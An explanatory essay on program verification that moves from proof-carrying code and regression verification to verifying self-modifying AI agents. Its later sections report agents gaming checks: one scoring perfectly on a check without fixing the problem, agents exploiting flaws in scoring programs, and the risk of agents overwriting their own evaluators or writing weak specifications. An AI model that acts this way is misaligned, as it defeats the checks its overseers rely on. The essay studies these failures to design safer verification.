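Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method in 1997. It has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for using them.
2. The author writes the code and supplies an invariant for each loop.
3. The author applies the policy to the code and invariants to produce a formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
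4. The author finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
5. The receiver calculates the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of it.

For the ring buffer with the AND rule, a policy might permit writes only to slots 0 to n − 1. The author supplies the invariant that i lies in that range. When n is at least 1, the verification condition is that 0 is in the range and that, if i is in the range, so is (i + 1) AND (n − 1). The proof is the short induction given at the start.

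Now suppose someone intercepts the program and replaces the rule with i ← i + 1. The receiver's formula then includes "if i is in the range, so is i + 1", which is false for i = n − 1, so neither the old proof nor any other can establish it. If someone alters the code and the receiver's check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula therefore calls tampering either detectable or harmless, and the receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the code. "Harmless" means only that the code obeys the policy, so the faulty AND rule with n = 10 would still pass.

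The receiver has to trust the policy, the proof checker and the program that calculates the formula. The checker can be very small. Necula estimates that a simple version of its core would take a couple of pages of code. The program that calculates the formula can be much larger, and in one later commercial system it had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in that program could make the receiver check a valid proof of the wrong formula.

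### Making the proof easier to find

Checking a proof takes a finite number of steps, so the receiver avoids the undecidable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe. But the receiver also rejects every safe program that arrives without a proof, including those whose authors can't find one.

Code authors, unlike a verifier that receives finished code, can change the code to make it easier to prove. Necula suggests adding a few run-time checks. A program that tests an index just before using it needs almost no proof that the index is in range. eBPF programmers add redundant checks for the same reason.

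Even so, Necula doubted that programmers could prove large programs safe from scratch, and suggested that compilers produce the proofs as they translate the code. Another way to keep the work manageable is to prove something about the change alone, using the old version as a starting point.

### Proving that two versions agree

Programmers often do regression testing, rerunning old tests on a new version to look for changed outputs. Strichman and Godlin's *Regression Verification* proposes replacing the tests with a proof that the outputs match. This should be easier than proving a program correct, partly because nobody has to write a specification, although someone still has to decide whether each difference is a bug or an intended change. A separate paper, Godlin and Strichman's *Regression verification*, gives another reason. Similar versions come with a ready-made invariant, namely that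 matching calls return matching results.

Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, illustrates the method with two functions for the greatest common divisor of two non-negative integers:

- gcd₁(a, b) returns a if b = 0, and otherwise returns gcd₁(b, a mod b).
- gcd₂(a, b) returns gcd₂(b, a mod b) if b > 0, and otherwise returns a.

Each function calls itself, so a tool that simply followed the calls might never finish. Instead, it replaces the inner call in both functions with the same unknown function, U. The tool assumes nothing about U except that equal inputs give equal outputs. This leaves two cases to compare:

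| Input | gcd₁ returns | gcd₂ returns |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | a | a |
| b > 0 | U(b, a mod b) | U(b, a mod b) |

The results match in both cases, which gives the step of an induction on the number of nested calls. The functions agree when they make no inner call, and if they agree on the inner call, they also agree on the outer one. So they return the same result on every input for which both terminate. The tool's proof does not rely on either function calculating a greatest common divisor.

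The restriction to non-negative integers matters. In C, gcd₁(5, −1) calls gcd₁(−1, 0) and returns −1, while gcd₂(5, −1) returns 5 immediately.

For a whole program, the tool first turns every loop into a function that calls itself, then starts with functions that call no others and works upwards. Once it has matched a pair of functions, it replaces calls to either one with the same unknown function, so it doesn't have to analyse their code again. Functions with identical text that call only matched functions need no analysis. The amount of work depends mainly on the size of the change and how far its effects spread.

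This method can't prove that some equivalent functions are equivalent, because it assumes little about U. Veitsman gives two versions of the factorial function. One returns 1 when n is 1 or less, while the other continues to n = 0. For n = 1, the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 × U(0). U(0) should be 1, but the tool has to allow it to be any number, so it can't prove that the results match.

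It also fails if one version does more work in each call. Suppose sum₁(n) returns n + (n − 1) + sum₁(n − 2) and sum₂(n) returns n + sum₂(n − 1), and both return n when n is 1 or less. For n = 3, the tool has to compare 3 + 2 + U(1) with 3 + U(2). Replacing the inner call in sum₂ with a copy of the function's body gives 3 + 2 + U(1) on both sides. Veitsman uses this method, and handles inputs near the stopping point separately by following the real calls. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* automates the choice of which calls to replace. The paper also describes a pair of functions for which no choice works, where one adds up an array from the front and the other from the back.

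Another approach is to search for a relation between the versions that is looser than equality. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, compare two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to n. The old function, g₁(n), calculates g₁(n − 1) + n. The new one, g₂(n, s), keeps a running total s and calls g₂(n − 1, s + n), which lets it run without using more of the stack at each call. Their solver found the relation

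g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s)

in about three seconds. When n is 0, both sides equal s. For larger n, g₂(n, s) equals g₂(n − 1, s + n), which by the relation is g₁(n − 1) + s + n, or g₁(n) + s. Starting with s = 0 shows that the two functions agree. The solver didn't need the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum, and in general the relation only has to describe how the versions differ. The solver can also find that no such relation exists, or run out of time. The tool treats integers as unbounded, so its proofs don't cover overflow.

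### Proving that a change causes no new failures

A bug fix is meant to change behaviour, so a proof of equivalence would fail even if the fix were perfect. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) proves a weaker property, based on assertions, which are conditions that must hold at particular points in the code. The new version passes if every input that makes it violate an assertion also makes the old version violate one.

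The main example copies text from a source buffer to a destination buffer with room for a given number of characters. The old version reads the next source character before checking whether there is room for it, while the new version checks first. When there is room for 0 characters, the old version reads a character it doesn't need, possibly from an invalid address.

To prove the new version safe on its own, a programmer would have to specify the size of both buffers, state that they don't overlap, and supply a loop invariant. Lahiri and colleagues instead put the assertion Valid(p) before every access to an address p, and leave Valid undefined. To rule out new failures, it is then enough to prove that the new version accesses only addresses that the old version also accesses. The tool proved this automatically. With the two versions swapped, it produced a counterexample with size 0 and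 an invalid source address.

The method can't catch a bug that both versions share. In this example, both write a zero after the loop to mark the end of the text, even if the size is 0 and the destination has no room for it, and the new version still passes.

The tool looks for a proof by combining both versions into one program that runs them from the same starting state. It lists simple relations between matching variables, such as "equal" or "no greater than", and repeatedly deletes any it can't prove from the others. In a fix to the mail program Sendmail, the new version resets a counter that the old version keeps increasing. The tool proved that the new counter is never larger than the old one, which was enough even though the two are not always equal. It proved all seven small examples in this part of the study, five of them from open-source programs, although one needed an extra fact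 that the researchers supplied by hand.

Lahiri and colleagues also used the method to reduce false alarms. They checked 127 versions of seven C programs for accesses through null pointers, which don't point to any object. Checking each new version alone produced warnings for 110 of them. Comparing it with the old version reduced this to 50, and assuming that called functions never fail reduced it to 22. They confirmed that two of the remaining warnings were real bugs caused by a change. They followed each loop for only two passes, so the absence of a warning isn't a proof.

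Some of the remaining warnings were false because the tool had too little information about the functions that a program calls. In one program, a function reports success only when it has set a pointer to a usable value, but the tool didn't account for this and warned that the pointer might be null. Analysing the called functions' code in place avoids the problem, but it ran out of memory on the largest program, which has about 9,000 lines.

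### Two language models try to prove their own code

Someone still has to find the proofs, and language models may be able to do much of this work. Amrollahi and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, tested two models in 2026 on tasks in Lean, the proof assistant. They used 189 tasks from a benchmark called Verina and 153 from another called VeriBench. Each task asks for one function and includes tests and a specification. The specification has a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each attempted every task in four steps:

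1. The model writes the function, with up to three retries if Lean can't compile it.
2. Lean runs the tests.
3. If the function passes, the model makes up to 50 attempts to prove that it meets the specification on every permitted input. After each failure, the model sees Lean's error message.
4. If those attempts fail, the model makes up to 50 attempts to prove that some permitted input violates the specification.

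Each program ended with one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 (15%) | 1 (1%) | 35 (19%) | 1 (1%) |
| Passed the tests but proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 (60%) | 59 (39%) | 101 (53%) | 43 (28%) |
| Failed a test | 10 (5%) | 61 (40%) | 8 (4%) | 52 (34%) |
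| Did not compile | 37 (20%) | 32 (21%) | 45 (24%) | 57 (37%) |

In total, 382 programs passed their tests. The models proved 66 of them correct and none wrong, and left 316 undecided.

The undecided programs, including the 113 that Opus wrote for Verina, may nearly all be correct. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most probably are, and every one they inspected was. The experiment therefore shows how often these models could prove their own code correct with this number of attempts, not that tests often accept wrong programs.

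The row of zeros is also weak evidence that the tests missed nothing. To prove a program wrong, the model had to guess an input that exposes the fault, then prove that the precondition permits that input and that the output violates the postcondition. Lean had no automatic search for such inputs, so a model could easily fail 50 times on a program with a rare fault.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that users have no machine-checked reason to trust code without a proof, even if it is correct. They also expect the undecided share to be higher for real software, because these tasks are short, self-contained functions. This is a good argument for training models to write proofs. But requiring a proof before accepting code would have rejected 83% of the programs that passed the tests, and most of those rejections would probably have been mistakes.

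The Verina and VeriBench figures are probably already too low for the best current models. With help from Trivet and LARK, newer models proved every valid LLVM rewrite and every larger GPU kernel in those studies. These results can't replace the earlier figures, because the tasks were different and Trivet and LARK prepared the problems for the models, but they suggest that the number of undecided programs depends heavily on the model and how much help it gets.

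### A SymPy bug written as a theorem

Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench, all in code that had passed its project's tests. One bug was in a SymPy function that lists the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original position. The function generated candidates and filtered out the ones that weren't derangements, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself.

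If the sequence is already sorted, the two comparisons are the same, so the bug has no effect. For the sequence 1, 0, the candidate 1, 0 leaves both items where they were, so the filter should reject it. The faulty filter compares it with 0, 1 and accepts it because both positions differ.

The specification covers every sequence and every candidate:

if the filter accepts candidate p for sequence s, then pᵢ ≠ sᵢ at every position i

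Lean accepted a proof that the corrected filter meets this condition and a proof that the faulty one doesn't, using 1, 0 as the counterexample. The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines.

These cases show that a short specification can distinguish a faulty version from its fix. But the researchers started from reports of known bugs, so the cases don't show that anyone would have written the specification beforehand. They also chose these six cases from about 20 attempts, partly because these were the clearest.

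### When the specification is wrong

A filter that rejects every candidate meets the derangement condition, since it never accepts anything wrong, but the function would then return nothing. Amrollahi and colleagues left the condition one-sided on purpose because they wanted to capture only this bug. Someone who used it as a full specification could prove a useless function correct.

A specification can also be so weak that every program meets it. This happens when the condition it sets on the result is always true, or when no input can satisfy its precondition, such as "i is below 0 and above 5". A proof checker will accept proofs that programs meet such specifications, because the statements proved are true. If a model is rewarded for finished proofs and can also choose the specification, writing a weak one is easier than writing correct code.

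Since few programs come with a specification, some tools infer one from past runs. Daikon, begun in the late 1990s, records the values of variables whenever a program enters or leaves a function. It checks a long list of possible conditions, such as x ≤ y or x ≠ 0, against these values and keeps the ones that held in every run. If the ring buffer's tests use only n = 8 and n = 16, such a tool could report that n is always one of those values. Someone could then prove under that assumption that the AND rule loses no readings. The proof would be valid but would not apply to a buffer with ten slots.

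A prover can remove inferred conditions that happened to hold only in the tests, but not conditions that describe a bug. For example, with n = 10, the AND rule always gives an index of 0 or 1, which is easy to prove. A tool that treated this condition as part of the specification would reject the correct division rule.

Specifications written by the author of the code have a similar weakness. Suppose a shop asks a model to write a discount for orders over $100, and the model includes orders of exactly $100. If it makes the same mistake in the specification, the proof will succeed. Charalambous and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking a model's proposed contract against the old version of the program. This check rejects contracts that are false for the old version, but accepts true ones that are too weak to be useful.

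Even with a good specification, a proof covers only the verified code. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions, and the researchers found none in the verified protocols. A verified ring buffer could fail in the same way if unverified code set n to 10.

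Rewriting a program in a proof assistant such as Lean adds another limit, because the proof then applies to the rewritten version and not to the code that people run. In one of the other SWE-bench cases, faulty Python code in the machine-learning library scikit-learn copies a row of numbers into both rows of a table, while the Lean version returns only one row. Both results violate the specification, so the verdict is the same here.

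### Checking the specification itself

One reply to these objections is that people can review the specification instead of the code. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that this is easier than reviewing a test suite, because a specification states the intended property directly, whereas a reader of tests has to guess it from examples. Reviewers may disagree about whether the property is the right one, but its meaning in Lean is exact. Experts would need to review each benchmark specification only once, however many models are tested against it.

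Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that this approach will work in everyday programming with language models. He argues that developers who accept most changes without reading them are unlikely to read specifications carefully, especially if a tool keeps asking them to confirm one or settle an unclear case. His example is Astrogator, which asks the user to confirm a formal description of the task and then compares the code with it. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones, leaving the developer to judge the rest, and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

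Livshits would rather enforce security rules while the model is generating the code, for example by making it add a bounds check to every array access. Such rules are also specifications and can also be too weak, but a team can write them once and apply them to every program. Review, too, works best when a specification is reused. A kernel's safety policy stays the same for years and covers thousands of changes, so it is worth reviewing carefully, whereas a new feature needs a new specification, which its reviewer may have only a few minutes to read.

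A team can also test a specification by breaking the code on purpose, which is called mutation. If the specification still accepts the broken version, it is too weak. In the derangement example, replacing the filter with one that rejects everything exposes the gap. For the ring buffer, replacing the division with an AND shows that "i stays between 0 and n − 1" isn't enough, because the faulty rule also meets it. The full specification rejects that rule.

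A mutation test is conclusive only if the tester finds a counterexample or proves that the broken version meets the specification. If a prover merely fails to prove the broken version correct, the specification may still allow it, just as the 316 undecided programs may be correct. Some edits leave behaviour unchanged, so the specification should allow them. Like any test, mutation finds only the gaps that the chosen edits expose.

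A third precaution is to have someone other than the code's author write the specification, working from the request and without seeing the code. This prevents the code's author from choosing a theorem that is easy to prove, which is why LARK generates its theorems from the task. In the discount example, a second author who read "over $100" correctly would write a condition that the faulty code can't meet, and the failed proof would reveal the disagreement. Two copies of the same model are less independent than two people from different teams, because the copies may misread a request in the same way. If the request is ambiguous, even independent authors can agree on the wrong reading, and only the person who made the request can correct it.

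## Agents that rewrite their own code

When an agent edits its own source code, accepting a faulty change can alter the system that proposes and checks changes, which stayed the same in the earlier cases. Suppose an agent speeds up the part of its code that runs tests, and the new version counts a test that times out as a pass. None of the tests for this change time out, so the agent accepts it. From then on, it also accepts changes that cause endless loops, including changes to itself, and later changes build on the faulty code.

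### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, accepts a change to its own code only with a proof that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal restatement. The machine starts with a program that works on its tasks and a proof searcher that looks for better code. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the rewards. Let u be the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The machine switches to new code w only if the searcher proves that

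u(switch to w now) > u(keep the current code and continue searching)

The right-hand side includes the benefit of any better code the searcher might find later. A real improvement can therefore fail this test if the machine would do better to wait.

The new code may replace almost everything, including the proof searcher. But the current searcher must first prove that the replacement is beneficial, taking into account every later change that the new searcher would allow. A change that would make the machine accept harmful code is therefore allowed only if the current searcher can prove it beneficial despite that harm.

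Schmidhuber proved that every accepted change is optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent and can express u. The axioms must also be true of the real environment, because a valid proof from a false axiom can approve a harmful change. The axioms serve as the specification here, so the specification gap applies to them too.

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only when it finds a proof that the change is an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no proof searcher can recognise every improvement, so the machine could run forever without changing anything. Nobody has found a practical way to supply such proofs for agents based on language models. For example, a new search tool might improve or worsen an agent's performance, depending on how its model was trained.

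### Benchmark scores in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats four steps:

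1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on benchmark tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step doesn't require a higher score, because a worse agent may lead to a better one later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their parents.

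After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one poor change made later improvements harder. This is direct evidence that an accepted fault affects later proposals and that keeping old versions helps.

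Part of the measured gain came from choosing the best of many noisy scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. The rest seems real. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never been tested on, and its changes still helped with a different language model.

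A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof. SWE-bench's tests accept some wrong patches, and they don't check whether the agent itself has become less secure or harder to understand. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that self-modification could make such problems worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and kept a record of every version. The agents couldn't edit the code that chose parents and maintained the archive. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score on a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to detect. Agents did this more often when they could read the checking code.

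*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can rewrite all its own code while running, including the procedure that decides how to update it. Unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, the agent doesn't have to prove that a change will help before making it. Instead, it uses scores from its environment to judge whether the change has helped. Because the agent can also rewrite the code that makes this judgment, accepting a faulty change can alter how it judges later ones.

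### Specifications that hold after retraining

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires each new agent program to meet a formal specification on every permitted input, whereas a benchmark covers only the inputs it contains. A planner language model writes programs that call other language models, and the system then trains those models to do the task better. A proof about the trained models would be out of date after the next round of training, so SEVerA's proofs assume nothing about what the models will return.

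One approach places each model call inside a wrapper. Suppose a customer-service agent must never refund a non-refundable ticket. The wrapper gets a proposed action from the model and checks it against the refund policy. If the action breaks the policy, the wrapper calls the model again, up to a limit. If every attempt fails, it returns a fallback that a verifier has already proved acceptable, such as refusing the request. The wrapper's output therefore always meets the policy, however bad the model is.

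The planner writes the rest of the program in a language such as Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. The verifier must prove that the whole program meets the user's specification, relying only on what each wrapper guarantees. If the proof fails, the planner gets the error message and tries again. Once a program passes, training can change the models' parameters without invalidating the proof.

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task and report no violations of the specifications. They cite earlier research in which unconstrained customer-service agents broke policies in 68–76% of interactions, but those were different agents, so the comparison doesn't measure SEVerA's effect precisely. The proof is meant to rule out violations, so the agents' task performance is more informative. On a set of programs that needed annotations before Dafny could verify them, SEVerA succeeded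 on 97.0%, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative.

The guarantee covers every permitted input and every setting of the models' parameters, but only for the properties in the specification. It also depends on Dafny's verifier and on the checkers the user supplies, such as the one that decides whether a refund is allowed. SEVerA also scores usefulness and keeps the best of the programs that pass, to avoid choosing an agent that refuses every request.

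### Updates that a verifier can't tell apart

Without a written specification, a verifier has to rely on whatever evidence it collects. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where this evidence is the same for a safe update and a harmful one. The updates are small programs or written notes that an agent keeps and uses in later tasks.

Let r(u) be everything the verifier reads about an update u, such as its scores on a fixed set of tasks. Two updates u and v are verifier-equivalent if

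r(u) = r(v)

The verifier applies some rule g to this evidence. For any such rule,

g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

g gets the same input for u and v, so it must give the same output. If u is safe and v is harmful, the verifier either wrongly accepts v or wrongly rejects u. Changing the threshold or recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because the evidence for u and v is still identical. The ring buffer's two index rules are verifier-equivalent if the verifier's only evidence is the test results for n = 8 and n = 16.

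Duan and colleagues show this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The verifier reads the task score and the number of steps. Four of the possible updates score 50 in five steps, so the verifier can't tell them apart. On a separate safety measure, which the verifier doesn't read, two of them score 50 and the other two, which disturb the sushi, score 0.

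Agents can also earn the same task scores with two different written notes but break more rules with one of them. The researchers generated 364 pairs of notes for customer-service agents, each pair differing in one instruction. In 168 pairs, agents earned exactly the same task scores with either note, but in 28 of those pairs, they violated the service's rules more often with one note.

### Comparing two runs

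The proposition applies only if the verifier's evidence stays the same, so DoppelVet collects more. When an agent proposes an update, the system takes five steps:

1. Generate alternative updates and run them on the same tasks, each in a separate copy of the agent.
2. Keep only the alternatives for which the original verifier would read exactly the same evidence.
3. Choose the one whose run looks most different from the proposed update's run. If no run looks different, leave the agent unchanged.
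4. Show both runs to a language model and ask how risky the proposed update is compared with the alternative. Repeat this with the runs in the opposite order and average the answers, because models can favour whichever run comes first.
5. Accept the update if the risk is low enough and it passes a set of fixed checks. Otherwise, reject it or leave the decision open, without changing the agent.

In the sushi example, a model given only the harmful run may not detect a problem. Adding a run that reaches the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi makes it clear that the agent could have avoided the harm.

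The researchers measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the simulated worlds, nine language models averaged 0.762 when they judged each update by itself and 0.940 when they used DoppelVet. Most of the gain came from weaker models. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.493 to 0.925, while Claude Opus 5 rose only from 0.994 to 0.996.

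On customer-service conversations, the average rose from 0.681 to 0.826, and some of the strongest models improved too. But these tests always compared the proposed update with a run already known to be safe. In real use, nobody would know whether that run was safe, so the method might do less well.

They also tested what happens when accepted updates accumulate. They started from 464 programs in the simulated worlds and put each through ten rounds of updates, with later monitoring and rollback turned off.

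| How the system accepted updates | Runs that accepted a harmful update | Runs that fell below their starting safety score | Runs still below it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One model judging each update by itself | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four model critics judging each update by itself | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

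With DoppelVet, two runs (0.43%) fell below their starting score, compared with 141 under the original rule. The fairest comparison is with the four critics, which also used a language model and let 31 runs fall below their starting score. DoppelVet accepted about 90% of the safe updates it was offered, so it didn't achieve this by rejecting everything.

These worlds have so few possible programs that the researchers could run every one. A real codebase has far too many possible changes for that, so a search may miss the alternative that would reveal the harm. The results for written notes are also much weaker. When agents used notes chosen by DoppelVet in 176 new conversations, they broke a rule in 34, compared with 40 for notes chosen by the original verifier. In the 24 cases where the two notes led to different numbers of violations, DoppelVet chose the safer one 16 times. Choosing at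 random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

A comparison also shows only which of two updates looks safer. If both disturb the sushi, the model may still rate one as safer. Duan and colleagues state that this rating doesn't certify either update as safe.

### Rules stored inside rewritable code

DoppelVet works only if the agent can't edit it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that this is true of every safeguard, and that no safety rule stored inside fully rewritable code is unconditionally safe. In their model, a program's text includes an evaluator V, which judges the program, and a modifier M, which writes the next version. If S simulates a program for a limited number of steps, each version e produces the next by

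e′ = M(V(S(e)))

Their argument has four steps:

1. A series of self-modifications can turn the program into any other text.
2. Some series of modifications therefore overwrites the safety rule.
3. The evaluator could block this, but it is also part of the program's text, so the program could overwrite the evaluator first.
4. Only something that the program can't write to can protect the rule unconditionally.

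The first step of the argument shows only that storing a safety rule in a program's code isn't enough to protect it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove this using an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through every possible text. But a particular program has its own evaluator, V, and modifier, M, which by the paper's own definition completely determine the next version. Suppose M changes only the code for ordinary tasks and copies everything else exactly, including V, the safety rule and M itself. The rule is in the first version and is copied into each new one, so by induction it is in every version. A program can therefore protect a rule stored in its own code.

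The induction requires a proof that M always copies the rule, which nobody can give if M is a language model writing free text. A programmer could add ordinary code that stops the model from editing the rule, but that code works only if the model can't edit it either. For today's agents, the verifier should therefore be somewhere the agent can't write to.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that human and institutional oversight is currently the only natural boundary of this kind, but ordinary access controls can provide one too. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that can edit its prompts, tools and notes but not its kernel, which holds the scoring programs, the budget and the acceptance rules. (This kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel or a GPU kernel.) When the agent proposes a change to itself, the kernel makes four checks:

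- The change affects at most 12 files, and none of them belong to the kernel.
- Scores do not fall by more than 0.03, either on tasks used to develop the change or on separate ones.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
- If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews the change before it takes effect, since such a large gain could be an error.

For tasks with hidden test data, the agents never learn their scores on that data, so they can't adjust their work to fit it.

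Keeping the verifier out of an agent's reach stops the agent from altering it, but doesn't make the verifier right. Ganesan reports that agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring programs four times, usually within one round. In another run, an agent chose the research problem and wrote its own scoring program, which ranked results in the wrong direction. The system had tested that program on known cases and had another agent look for flaws in it, but neither check caught the error. There is little evidence yet about how well the kernel evaluates self-modifications. Ganesan reports one case, in which the system tried to adopt working notes it had written for itself and the kernel rejected them because of the cost.

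### How small error rates add up

Even a good verifier makes occasional false acceptances, and a self-modifying agent may accept hundreds of changes. If each accepted change has an independent probability p of being faulty, the probability that k of them include at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance that an accepted change is faulty | After 10 changes | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes |
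|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any fault below 5% over 100 changes, the probability that each change is faulty has to be about 1 in 2,000 or lower. An estimated 11% of accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. At that rate, ten accepted changes would have a 69% chance of including at least one faulty change.

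DoppelVet's low error rate would also add up over more rounds. Four of its 464 runs accepted a harmful update within ten rounds. If that rate stayed the same, about 8% of runs would accept one within 100 rounds.

Changes to a self-modifying agent are rarely independent. An accepted fault may make later ones more likely, as in the agent that counted timeouts as passes. Suppose each of the first 50 changes has a 1% chance of being faulty, and then a fault in the verifier raises that chance to 20%. The next 50 changes will contain ten faults on average, instead of 0.5.

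Faults can also cluster. If an agent repeats a mistake in several changes, the chance of at least one fault may be below 63%, but a run with any faults will contain more of them. At a 1% fault rate, the average is still one per hundred changes, whether or not the faults are independent.

Keeping old versions makes it possible to undo a faulty change, but someone has to notice the fault first, and by then later changes may depend on it. Monitoring accepted changes can help detect faults. DoppelVet does this, and restores the version from before the update if a fixed check fails.

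Small permitted losses can add up even if the verifier never makes a mistake. The Infinity Machine's kernel lets each new version cost up to 1.5 times as much as the current one. Ten changes that each use the full allowance would all pass, but together they would multiply the cost by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Comparing each version with a fixed starting point as well as its predecessor would prevent this.
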